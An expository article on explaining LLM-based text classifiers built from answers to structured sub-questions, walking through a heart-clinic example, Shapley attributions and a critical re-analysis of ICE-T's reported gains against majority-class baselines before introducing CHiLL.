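# Explaining classifier decisions built from an LLM's answers to structured questions

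## From an LLM's answers to a classifier's decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does with email. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue the text it is given. It can classify documents without further training. In direct classification, someone gives the LLM a document, asks for its category and reads the category from the reply. This is also called zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no labelled examples.

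Such a prompt produces only a verdict, but a doctor or loan officer who has to defend it needs more. Instead, the LLM can answer smaller questions about the text, and a statistical model simple enough for people to read can turn the answers into a decision. For example, a heart clinic might want to use referral letters to identify patients who need an urgent appointment. It would proceed as follows.

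1. Someone, perhaps a cardiologist, writes the sub-questions, a fixed list that applies to every letter. Does the letter mention chest pain at rest? Does it mention an earlier heart attack? Does it mention a recent normal heart tracing?
2. An LLM, in the role of the extractor, reads each letter and answers each sub-question.
3. A program codes the answers as numbers. Muric, Delay and Minton (2024), in *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*, write 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unknown. "Yes, yes, no" becomes the answer vector (1, 1, 0).
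4. The clinic takes old letters for which it knows the right outcome and trains a final classifier, such as logistic regression or a small decision tree, to predict the outcome from the answer vector. A new letter then goes through the same questions and the same coding.

The extractor does not receive the labels, and the final classifier does not receive the text of the letter. For the last step, the clinic could instead write its own rule, such as "urgent if two answers point that way". Muric and colleagues object that real documents satisfy some criteria and fail others, and that there are soon too many combinations of answers for any hand-written rule to cover. The number of combinations grows from 8 with three yes/no questions to over a million with twenty. If the clinic has labelled letters, it can fit weights to them that cover every combination.

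### What the sub-questions replace

An LLM will also give reasons if the prompt asks for them, which is much less work than the four steps above, but it is hard to know whether those reasons affected the verdict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce explanations that people find convincing. When an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be worse than none.

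There is some evidence that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compares plausibility ratings from the LLM GPT-4o with a faithfulness score based on activation patching (swapping a model's internal activations between runs to see which of them drive the output). The correlation is positive on both datasets. However, the sample is small, as the paper acknowledges, and a correlation across models is of little help to a clinic judging one model's explanation for one letter. Written reasons also have no fixed structure, so explanations for different letters can't be compared column by column to see what usually tips the decision.

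The older way to build an accurate text classifier is to train a network directly on the labels. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) compares this with logistic regression over an LLM's answers. BERT, a widely used language encoder, turns a medical note into 768 numbers, which a logistic layer weights and adds. The regression over the LLM's answers has the same form. The only difference is that a doctor can say what each number in the answer vector means, while no one can say what any of BERT's 768 numbers means.

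The readable layer can also be put inside the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) have ChatGPT propose concepts for a task. They then score every training text for its similarity to each concept and train one neuron per concept to reproduce those scores. A linear layer on top makes the classification, and a concept's contribution is its weight times its activation. The method is appealing because it avoids putting 476 separate questions to an LLM about each of the 560,000 training texts in DBpedia, one of their datasets, which would take 266,560,000 calls. But an activation of 0.37 is harder to dispute than a "no" next to a letter. Their best accuracy also relies on a correction step that uses the true label to set the scores of every other class's concepts to zero, so the neurons learn something about the label along with the concept.

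Researchers mostly compare such designs using one of three measures. Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier gets right. It means little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class (90% if nine letters in ten are routine). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged letters that really are urgent, and recall, the share of urgent letters that the classifier flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent letter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Micro-averaged F1, which pools the counts over all classes before calculating F1, equals accuracy when every text has one true label and gets one prediction.

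### Working through one letter

Suppose the clinic chooses logistic regression. The model multiplies each answer $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products to an intercept $b$, and converts the resulting score $s$ into a probability $p$:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The score is the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, so a yes to a question with a weight of 1.5 multiplies the odds of urgency by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, whatever the other answers are. Training finds the intercept and weights that make the clinic's past labels most probable.

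Suppose training yields an intercept of −0.5 and weights of 1.5 for pain at rest, 0.8 for an earlier heart attack and −1.2 for a normal tracing. For one letter, the extractor answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third. The score is −0.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the probability is 0.858. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier marks the letter as urgent.

A cardiologist then reads it and sees that the pain came on while the patient was climbing stairs, so the first answer should have been no. She changes it and reruns the final classifier. The score falls to 0.3 and the probability to 0.574, which is still urgent. Then she notices that the heart attack was the father's. When she corrects that answer too, only the intercept remains, the probability drops to 0.378, and the decision reverses. Correcting an answer and rerunning the classifier is an intervention. It needs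 no access to the LLM and can be done on a pocket calculator. She could have worked out beforehand that neither correction alone would reverse the decision, since correcting only the heart attack answer leaves the probability at 0.731.

The numbers used to code the answers also affect the result. If the extractor had answered "unknown" for chest pain, the coded value of 0.5 would have given a score of 1.05 and a probability of 0.741. This coding treats an unmentioned symptom as halfway between yes and no. That may be wrong, because a family doctor who doesn't mention pain at rest probably saw a patient without it.

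### Which answer mattered most

The cardiologist may want a ranking of the answers as well as a decision. The natural way to rank them is by contribution, the amount by which an answer raises or lowers the score compared with some reference answer $r_i$. In a linear score this is $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and the choice of $r_i$ matters a good deal. The table shows contributions for the uncorrected answers against two references: a letter for which every answer is no, and the average letter. Half of all letters mention pain at rest, a quarter mention an earlier heart attack and 60% mention a normal tracing.

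| Sub-question | Weight | Answer | Contribution against "all no" | Average answer | Contribution against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at rest | 1.5 | yes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Earlier heart attack | 0.8 | yes | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Recent normal tracing | −1.2 | no | 0 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

The missing tracing contributes nothing when the letter is compared with "all no", but it contributes more than the heart attack when the letter is compared with the average letter, because most letters report a normal tracing, which lowers their scores. Both columns are correct. The contributions relative to "all no" sum to 2.3, which takes the score from −0.5 to 1.8, and those relative to the average letter sum to 2.07, which takes it from the average letter's score of −0.27 to 1.8.

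Contributions measured against "all no" depend on how the questions happen to be worded, so "all no" isn't a neutral baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with gender as one input. Being male contributes nothing if the modeller codes male as 0, but −10 if the modeller codes male as 1, even though the person is the same and the models are equivalent. The same thing would happen if the clinic asked "Is a recent normal tracing missing?" The weight would become +1.2, the intercept would become −1.7 and every probability would stay the same. But for a letter with no recent normal tracing, the contribution against "all no" would change from 0 to 1.2, while the contribution against the average would remain 0.72. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the average has a drawback too, because it can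 include values that no real letter has, such as 0.25 for a heart attack.

The explanation also depends on whose average is used for comparison. *Do not explain without context* (2021) uses a toy credit score equal to 5/3 times wages plus 2/3 times savings. For the same customer, wages had the most positive effect when the customer was compared with the whole population, and the most negative when compared with customers who had paid off their credit. The comparison with successful borrowers is the useful one for somebody who wants to know what to change.

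The contributions against the average have a well-known name. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the answers, and the payoff is the output that one would expect from the model knowing only some of the answers. Reveal the answers one at a time, note how much each one shifts the expected output, and average over every possible order: the result is the answer's Shapley value. For a complicated model the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In a linear model with independent inputs, an answer causes the same shift whenever it arrives, so the averaging changes nothing and the Shapley value is just $w_i(x_i - \text{average}_i)$, which is the last column of the table. (The corollary in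 which Lundberg and Lee state this gives the intercept as the starting point. The sums come out only from the average score, −0.27 here, and that is how the paper defines the base value elsewhere.)

Answers to a questionnaire are probably not independent. For example, patients with an earlier heart attack presumably have fewer normal tracings. Whether the formula still holds depends on how one fills in the answers not yet revealed. The "interventional" version draws them from all letters, regardless of what is already known, and the formula then holds for any linear model. The "observational" version draws them only from letters that match the known answers. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) points out that the formula then holds only under independence.

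The interventional version seems better for explaining a decision. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that supports this. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features both ways, and simulated applicants resetting their top-ranked features to the average one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell far more under the interventional ranking. Observational values spread credit over correlated inputs, including inputs that the model does not use. In a second model, which predicted mortality without using body mass index, body mass index still received credit. This is a fault when the values are used to explain a refusal, but it can be useful elsewhere, for instance when an auditor suspects that a model relies on a protected attribute through proxies.

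A Shapley explanation also depends on which output it explains. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) find that the most important feature can change depending on whether one explains the same model's log odds, probability or final accept-or-reject decision, and they conclude that no unique Shapley explanation of a model exists. The clinic's letter is a mild example. Against "all no", pain at rest gets nearly twice as much credit as the heart attack for the score, but the two tie for the decision, because either yes alone lifts the letter over the threshold and the Shapley rule splits the credit equally. This is less of a problem for a linear final classifier, because anybody can recompute an explanation that states its reference point and output.

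### The link that can be checked and the link that cannot

All of this concerns the step from the LLM's answers to the classifier's decision. Anyone who has the weights can verify that step exactly. Even for a large ensemble of decision trees, one can compute exactly how much each answer contributed, though nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once.

The step from text to answers is harder to explain, because the LLM produces "yes" from the letter by a computation that no one can follow. The cardiologist can check whether the answer is right by comparing it with the letter, but she can't see what produced it. The LLM may have answered yes to pain at rest because the whole letter sounded alarming. The answer would then carry information about urgency beyond what the sub-question asks, which is called leakage. In that case, the explanation "1.5 for pain at rest" would be accurate for the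 final classifier but misleading for the system as a whole.

Only half of the system is open to inspection. The usual argument for readable models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation added afterwards is a second model that imitates the first. If it did so perfectly, it could replace the original, so in practice it must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Even an imitation that matched every output might use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well rely on age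 and criminal history, which correlate with race, and that the fitted model does not show whether COMPAS uses those features or race itself.

Rudin rejects the standard objection that readable models must predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model of three rules about age, sex and prior offences performed about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130-odd factors. In a project on failures of New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while readable results led to data corrections that helped more than the choice of algorithm. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model does equally well, or, as a weaker rule, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform. Her evidence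 comes largely from her own applied work, and she concedes that some task might need a black box, though she has not encountered one.

Text does not easily meet the condition about meaningful features, because a referral letter has no columns. The extractor supplies them, which lets the argument apply to the final step, but it also puts a black box before that step. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for people to comprehend or is proprietary, and a commercial LLM is both. The pipeline therefore moves the opacity upstream without removing it. This is still an improvement, because a nurse can check the answer to "Does the letter mention pain at rest?" in half a minute, but cannot check the answer to "Is this urgent?" that quickly.

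The two-link design predates its use with LLMs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) define a concept bottleneck as a model of the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the raw input $x$ to human-specified concepts and $f$ maps those concepts to a prediction, so the input can influence the prediction only through the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses the same structure, with "concept detectors" for $g$ and a "front-end model" for $f$. In the clinic's pipeline, the extractor is $g$ and the final classifier is $f$.

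Koh and colleagues tested the design on two image tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The second was to identify the species in 11,788 bird photographs, out of 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. It did reduce accuracy on the birds, where it got 20% to 24% of species wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, so the trade-off that Rudin disputes can appear when the features have to be extracted from raw pixels. The researchers then simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

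Corrections did not help every bottleneck this much. They worked best when $f$ had learned from true concepts, although that version did slightly worse without corrections. An LLM pipeline normally trains the final classifier on the extractor's answers, including its mistakes. The clinic's weight of 1.5 therefore applies to a yes from the extractor, and a cardiologist's yes would deserve a slightly different weight. On the x-rays, corrections also helped less when $f$ was a plain linear layer. Koh and colleagues could not explain this result, which is a concern for anyone using logistic regression. They also trained a network mainly to predict the final grade, with little weight on the concepts. Its concept values no longer matched their names, and replacing them with the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

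*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the values of concepts that are present in an image and reruns the classifier. As a control, it repeats this with the same number of edits but with the pairing between names and values scrambled. The comparison indicates that the benefit of the edits depends on the concepts matching their names.

Interventions have two limits even when the entries are named correctly. First, an intervention changes a number inside the model, not the patient. Swelling may predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the swelling entry can improve the model's grade even if reducing the actual swelling would not help the joint. Second, the text must affect the decision only through the answers. If the clinic also gave the letter to the final classifier to gain a little accuracy, the classifier might still react to the chest pain described there after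 the cardiologist had removed it from the answers.

So the value of an intervention depends on the link that nobody can inspect. Koh and colleagues recommend measuring how often the predicted concepts are right on examples held back from training. For the clinic, cardiologists would answer the sub-questions for a few hundred letters, and their answers would be compared with the extractor's. This check is sensible but can miss errors, because if those letters share the quirks of the training data, an extractor that relies on those quirks will pass.

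## Screening patients and contracts with five questions (ICE-T)

In the heart clinic example, a cardiologist wrote the sub-questions. Muric and colleagues wanted a method that also works without an expert, so in their Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T), an LLM both writes and answers the questions. The method came out of a consulting project at InferLink for a client that needed a classifier for biomedical texts. The classifier had to perform about as well as human experts, give interpretable results and help find mislabelled examples. Fine-tuned BERT models and ordinary prompts had not met these requirements. The client's data are confidential, so the published evidence comes from public datasets.

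### From one question to five

The user starts with a "primary" question, the one the classifier has to answer. A program sends it to GPT-4 and asks for four yes/no questions that would help to answer it. Muric and colleagues used the first list GPT-4 returned, without editing it. The remaining steps are the same as at the heart clinic. The extractor answers all five questions for every document, and an off-the-shelf classifier learns from the coded answers (with 0.5 for "unknown") and the labels.

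The paper's worked example is a clinical trial that admits only patients who speak English. Medical records seldom state whether a patient speaks English, so the primary question is hard to answer. The paper suggests four more questions about indirect evidence that the records might contain. They ask whether the patient needed an interpreter, whether the notes show communication in English, whether the patient completed any consent forms in English, and whether staff commented on the patient's ability to speak it.

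Suppose one patient's record never mentions language. The extractor might answer "no" to the interpreter question and "unknown" to the other four, which gives the answer vector (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Another patient's record notes that her daughter translated from Portuguese, which might give (0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0). An LLM that has to classify the first patient directly must decide for itself how to interpret the missing information, but the final classifier can learn this from the labels. If nearly all the training patients whose records don't mention language speak English, the classifier learns to answer "yes" for the first vector.

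In the actual experiments, GPT-4 wrote a different list of questions for this criterion. One was whether the records indicate a language preference, and a yes could mean a preference for English or Portuguese.

### The reported gains

Muric and colleagues tried the method on 17 yes/no tasks, 12 of which use the same medical records. The records come from the 2018 National NLP Clinical Challenge (n2c2), a public competition that Stubbs, Filannino and colleagues describe in *Cohort selection for clinical trials* (2019). They annotated the records of 288 patients against a list of eligibility criteria for an imaginary trial. All the patients have diabetes, and each record contains two to five clinical notes. The standard split gives 202 patients for training and 86 for testing.

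In the other five tasks, the classifier decides whether a tweet favours Catalan independence, whether a paragraph from a company report is about climate, whether a sentence gives medical advice, whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and whether a sentence in a company's terms of service is unfair to consumers.

For comparison, the LLM also classified each document directly, using only the primary question. With GPT-3.5 as the extractor, average micro-F1 rose from 0.683 for direct classification to 0.845 for ICE-T. With GPT-4, it rose from 0.700 to 0.892. Both models were versions from early 2024, and the gap might differ for newer models. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 with five questions matched or beat GPT-4 with one question on all but two tasks, but its results table shows three exceptions. The paper concludes that the method lets a small model do the work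 of a larger one.

### What a constant guess would score

The results look much less impressive next to a majority-class baseline, which the main table omits. The chosen metric, micro-F1, is the same as accuracy on tasks like these, so ignoring the rare class barely lowers a classifier's score. Muric and colleagues, however, chose it because they consider it particularly useful when one class is rare.

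In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on the same 86 patients. Their appendix lists how many patients met each criterion, which gives a baseline for the medical tasks. Only three drank more than the recommended weekly limit, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right for 83 of 86 patients, or 0.965. With either model, ICE-T scores exactly 0.965 on this criterion and on whether patients make their own medical decisions, which 83 of the 86 do.

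The table below converts the published scores into the number of patients, out of 86, classified correctly. The last column comes from Wornow and colleagues, who also asked GPT-4 for direct verdicts but defined the criteria more carefully.

| Criterion | Always the commoner answer | GPT-4, direct | ICE-T, GPT-3.5 | ICE-T, GPT-4 | GPT-4, direct, refined definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal surgery or bowel obstruction | 56 | 69 | 70 | 76 | 69 |
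| Advanced heart disease | 45 | 68 | 65 | 78 | 75 |
| Alcohol above weekly limit | 83 | 68 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Aspirin to prevent heart attack | 68 | 74 | 74 | 77 | 74 |
| Creatinine (a kidney marker) above normal | 62 | 42 | 62 | 75 | 78 |
| Dietary supplement in past two months | 44 | 42 | 66 | 70 | 78 |
| Drug abuse | 83 | 71 | 84 | 84 | 85 |
| Speaks English | 73 | 20 | 85 | 83 | 84 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) from 6.5% to 9.5% | 51 | 45 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
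| Major diabetes complication | 43 | 49 | 70 | 76 | 78 |
| Makes own medical decisions | 83 | 57 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Heart attack in past six months | 78 | 73 | 79 | 82 | 84 |
| **All 1,032 decisions** | **769** | **678** | **893** | **948** | **951** |
| **Share correct** | **0.745** | **0.657** | **0.865** | **0.919** | **0.922** |

When asked directly, GPT-4 did worse on eight of the twelve criteria than a constant guess that ignores the record. ICE-T with GPT-4 made 270 more correct decisions than direct classification and 179 more than the constant guess, since direct classification made 91 fewer than the constant guess. With GPT-3.5, ICE-T made 124 more correct decisions than the constant guess.

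Most of ICE-T's gain over the constant guess comes from criteria that split the patients fairly evenly. With GPT-4, it classifies 20 to 33 more patients correctly than the constant guess on abdominal surgery, advanced heart disease, supplements, HbA1c and diabetes complications, and 9 to 13 more on aspirin, creatinine and English. On the four criteria where one class has no more than eight test patients, the difference is never more than four. Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues (2019), who entered the same competition without an LLM, warn in *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* that nobody can tell skill from luck with so few cases. Muric and colleagues followed similar reasoning when they dropped a thirteenth criterion, recent ketoacidosis, because no test patient met it, but they kept three criteria that each have only three patients in the smaller class.

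Classifiers with equal accuracy can behave differently. The appendix to the ICE-T paper also reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which counts the rare class as much as the common one. On the alcohol criterion, the scores with GPT-4 correspond to finding one of the three heavy drinkers and wrongly flagging one other patient. This gives the same accuracy as flagging nobody, but it is slightly more useful because it finds one heavy drinker.

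Macro-F1 also makes it possible to recognise a constant guess. If a share $m$ of the cases belongs to the common class, a classifier that always predicts that class has precision $m$ and recall 1 on it, so its F1 there is $2m/(1+m)$. Its F1 on the rare class is 0. The average is

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

With GPT-3.5, six of the seventeen ICE-T results fit this formula to three decimals: alcohol, medical decisions, creatinine, climate, human rights and unfair terms. In these six tasks, the final classifier's predictions apparently did not depend on any of the five answers. With GPT-4, only the human rights result fits the formula. On that task, direct classification has a higher macro-F1 than ICE-T with both models.

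### Calling every contract clause fair

The unfair-terms task shows how misleading the headline measure can be. It uses UNFAIR-ToS, which *LexGLUE* (2021) describes as a dataset of 50 terms-of-service contracts from platforms such as YouTube and eBay. Annotators marked each sentence for eight types of term that may violate consumers' rights under EU law. For example, "Please check the latest rates before you make your call" is fair, but a sentence that lets the company change the rates at any time without notice is unfair. *Text to Trust* (2025) counts 8,382 fair sentences out of 9,414, so calling every sentence fair would score 0.890 on that measure.

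Muric and colleagues single out this task as a significant improvement because GPT-3.5's score rises from 0.335 to 0.887, but the improved classifier labeled all 964 test sentences fair and found no unfair terms. A classifier that labels every sentence fair and scores 0.887 has a macro-F1 of 0.887/1.887 = 0.470, which is the macro-F1 they report.

GPT-4 scored 0.889 with ICE-T and 0.837 with direct classification. Based on the published F1 scores, GPT-4 with ICE-T flagged two of the 109 unfair sentences and raised no false alarms, while direct classification caught 43 but raised 91 false alarms. A consumer organisation looking for unfair terms would surely prefer direct classification, despite its lower score.

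The failure may be due to the questions, which GPT-4 wrote from the general language of the EU directive on unfair terms. None of them names any of the eight clause types the annotators were looking for. One asks whether the consumer had a chance to negotiate the contract, which a reader can almost never tell from a single sentence of standard terms. A question such as "Does this sentence let the company change its terms without notice?" would have matched the labels much more closely.

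On the other non-medical tasks, GPT-4 gains little over direct classification. Accuracy rises by about four points on Catalan independence, to 0.604 (guessing gets about 0.50), and by about one point on climate, to 0.925. On medical advice, all three F1 scores are identical to those for direct classification, so the final classifier probably just reproduced the answer to the primary question. The published scores imply that always guessing the same class would average about 0.75 over all 17 tasks. ICE-T's averages of 0.845 and 0.892 are clearly better than this, while both direct classifiers are worse.

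### Better questions or more information?

Even the gains that remain after comparison with the baseline do not show that five questions are better than one, because ICE-T's final classifier learned from labelled examples (202 for each medical criterion), while the direct classifier saw none.

This matters most where the labels follow a convention that nobody would guess from the question. In the n2c2 data, as Spasic and colleagues explain, most criteria require positive evidence in the record, but annotators assumed that patients spoke English and made their own decisions unless the record showed otherwise. GPT-4's scores for the English criterion imply that, when asked directly, it identified only 8 of the 73 English speakers, presumably because it did not apply this assumption and the other records don't say what language the patient speaks. (The ICE-T paper doesn't say how it scored an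 "unknown" from the direct classifier.) GPT-3.5 was right about 79 of the 86 patients on the same question. GPT-4 probably required more explicit evidence, since it is hard to believe that it was so much worse at reading.

The supplements criterion looks like another case of this. GPT-4's direct scores match those of a classifier that never outputs yes. For heart disease, the primary question was wrong. The n2c2 definition requires two of four conditions: taking two or more heart medications, an earlier heart attack, current angina, or ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart). The ICE-T question asks only whether the patient is taking two or more medications. A direct classifier could answer it perfectly and still fail to match many of the labels.

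Wornow and colleagues fixed such problems in the prompt. They looked at a few training patients who met each criterion and a few who did not, then rewrote the definitions by hand. Under the new wording, patients are assumed to speak English unless the record indicates otherwise, and a multivitamin always counts as a supplement. GPT-4's score on the competition's measure rose from 0.85 to 0.93. On the twelve criteria that ICE-T covers, this direct classifier made 951 correct decisions and ICE-T made 948, practically a tie.

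The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Wornow and colleagues had GPT-4 read each note separately, combined its verdicts by hand-chosen rules, and compared several prompting strategies on the test patients. Still, it is a serious problem for the claim that decomposition improves accuracy. With the same family of model and the same patients, an hour or two of work on the wording of each question might have achieved as much as four extra questions and 202 labels. That would leave interpretability as the main reason to use ICE-T for this kind of screening. (A 2026 study of credit risk, discussed later, makes its own comparison with direct classification.)

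One advantage of the extra labels is that ICE-T's final classifier can learn from a few hundred labelled records that a record counts as English if it doesn't mention language. Somebody at a hospital had to notice that convention before they could write it into the prompt. But older methods can learn from labelled records too. Spasic and colleagues combined word counts, hand-written text patterns and conventional machine learning in less than two person-months. Their published results work out at 912 correct decisions on the same twelve criteria, which is more than ICE-T made with GPT-3.5 and 36 fewer than it made with GPT-4.

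### What the extra questions add

A control experiment that trained the final classifier on the answer to the primary question alone would have shown how much the other four answers add. The ICE-T paper comes close to this in a sensitivity analysis. Muric and colleagues had GPT-4 write nine secondary questions for each task, collected GPT-3.5's answers to all ten questions, and trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) on randomly chosen subsets. They repeated this 100 times.

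With one answer, the classifier's average micro-F1 was 0.76. Three more answers raised it to 0.80, and the rest brought it to 0.82. The 0.76 is well above the 0.683 that GPT-3.5 scored when asked directly, even though the single answer was usually not the answer to the primary question. The labels were presumably responsible for this part of the improvement. However, 0.76 is hardly better than a constant guess, which scores about 0.75. Further questions added six points, so they seem to help, but with quickly diminishing returns.

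These averages are also lower than the 0.845 in the main results, even with twice as many questions. One reason is that the sensitivity analysis used the same type of classifier throughout. For the main results, the researchers trained seven types, tested them all on the test set, and reported whichever scored highest there. A test set is meant for measuring performance on cases that played no part in building the classifier, but the researchers also used it to choose the classifier. With 86 patients and an accuracy of about 0.9, chance alone moves a score by around three percentage points either way, so the highest of seven scores tends to be partly luck. This effect is smaller here because the seven classifiers use the same answers and will make many of the same mistakes. I would be surprised if choosing the classifier this way explained the 179 extra correct decisions, but it could easily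 explain a lead of one or two patients. The researchers could have chosen using the scores from the cross-validation they had already run on the training data.

### Can an expert trace the decision?

ICE-T's other claim is that experts can trace each decision back to the answers and see which of them mattered most. Whether they can depends on the final classifier. The seven types included single decision trees and naive Bayes, which people can read fairly easily. They also included random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost, which combine many trees, and nearest neighbours, which compares a document with similar training examples. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that interpretability varies with the type of classifier. However, it selects the type by accuracy and does not report which one was chosen for each task, so readers can't tell how many of the 17 classifiers a person could follow.

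With only five questions, though, this problem has a simple solution. Each question has three possible answers, so there are $3^5 = 243$ possible answer vectors. Someone could run even the most complicated final classifier on all of them and print the verdicts in a table. A doctor could look up a patient's row and see which changes to the answers would reverse the verdict. Exact Shapley values would also take little computation, since five answers have only 32 subsets. The table would completely describe the step from answers to decision, but it would not explain why the classifier treats a particular combination as it does, and some rows would correspond to no training patient.

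The questions are a bigger obstacle, because three of the five for heart disease ask, in slightly different words, whether the patient takes more than one heart medication. If the extractor gets this wrong, it will probably get it wrong three times, and a doctor who corrects one answer may see no change in the verdict. The medication's contribution would also be split across the three questions, making each look less important than the medication is. The medication question covers only one of the four conditions in the criterion, so "takes two heart medications" may accurately explain why the classifier marked the criterion as met without being enough to show that the patient meets it.

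Some of the unedited questions are odd in other ways. The ones about supplements address "you", as if the patient were filling in a form. One about abdominal surgery asks for operations "not explicitly mentioned above", which makes sense only to someone who has read the previous questions. An expert would have caught these problems in a few minutes. Muric and colleagues say expert-written questions generally did better in their own small trials, but they used the LLM's questions to keep the experiment reproducible and to show what the method can do without an expert. In CHiLL, the next case, a radiologist wrote the questions.

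No experts took part in ICE-T's evaluation, so the claim that experts can understand and audit its decisions is untested. Wornow and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4's written reasons, in which two clinicians checked 486 of them against the patients' records. The clinicians judged 89% of the reasons fully correct when GPT-4's decision agreed with the label, and 67% even when it disagreed.

The second figure may reflect wrong labels or criteria that leave room for reasonable disagreement, since the two annotators' Cohen's kappa was only 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Clinicians may also find a well-written reason convincing even when it supports the wrong decision. Either way, the check does not measure faithfulness.

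The kappa is also relevant to one of the original purposes of ICE-T, finding mislabelled examples. A patient whose five answers all point to yes but whose label is no would be worth rechecking, and the n2c2 records probably contain such cases. The paper says that the method made it possible to correct labels in the confidential project, but it gives no figures and does not repeat this on public data.

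### Stated limits and later work

Muric and colleagues name two main limitations. Poor questions produce poor results, and reducing an answer to 0, 0.5 or 1 can lose nuance. They propose letting the system search for the questions that would improve it most, trying other ways to code the answers, and extending the method from yes/no tasks to several categories or numerical predictions.

Cost could be another limitation, since ICE-T needs 60 answers per patient for its twelve medical criteria. The cost depends on how the questions are grouped into prompts. At January 2024 prices, Wornow and colleagues spent $133 to screen 86 patients with GPT-4 when they assessed all the criteria in one prompt per note. Using a separate prompt for each criterion and note cost $1,022 and was no more accurate. Even that was only about $12 per patient, compared with an estimated $35 for manual screening.

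No independent replication of ICE-T appears to have been published. A partial replication would be fairly easy because the researchers released the LLMs' answers and the code that trains the final classifiers. Anyone could use these to add the missing baseline, choose the classifier by cross-validation, or train on the primary answer alone. The researchers cannot release the full code for the first half, in which the LLM reads the text, because the medical records are confidential.

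In the closest later work, *Clinical trial cohort selection using Large Language Models on n2c2 Challenges*, Tai and Tannier (2025) tested direct classification on the same records with seven open models. They found that worked examples in the prompt helped, especially when they chose the examples in light of earlier mistakes. But Wornow and colleagues had found that adding one example to GPT-4's prompt slightly lowered the scores, perhaps because it more than doubled the prompt's length. So it is unclear how much a direct classifier would gain from seeing some of ICE-T's labels.

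Tai and Tannier used only models they could run on their own computers, because the n2c2 licence forbids sharing the data. They point out that earlier studies that used OpenAI's models on these records do not discuss whether the licence allows it. A hospital using ICE-T would have to establish whether it may share its own patients' records in this way, or find an extractor it can run itself.

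## A radiologist's questions for medical records (CHiLL)

CHiLL, short for Crafting High-Level Latents, appeared a year before ICE-T and avoids two of its weaknesses, because a medical expert writes the sub-questions and the extractor is small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. McInerney and colleagues wanted to keep the kind of risk score that doctors already like, with a few named inputs and visible weights. Somebody often has to read through the patient's notes to fill in those inputs. CHiLL instead uses Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google that fits on one graphics card.

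### From a note to a probability

The expert writes a prompt template for each sub-question, with a gap for the patient's text. Once a program has filled the gap, the LLM assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In the binary version of CHiLL, the answer to question $n$ is 1 if "yes" is the most probable token and 0 otherwise:

$$f_n^{\text{binary}} = \mathbb{I}\left[\operatorname{argmax}_z\ \text{LLM}(z \mid t_n(x)) = \text{yes}\right]$$

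Here $t_n(x)$ is template $n$ filled with text $x$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true. The continuous version uses the probability of "yes" as a share of the probability of either answer:

$$f_n^{\text{cont}} = \frac{\text{LLM}(\text{yes} \mid t_n(x))}{\text{LLM}(\text{yes} \mid t_n(x)) + \text{LLM}(\text{no} \mid t_n(x))}$$

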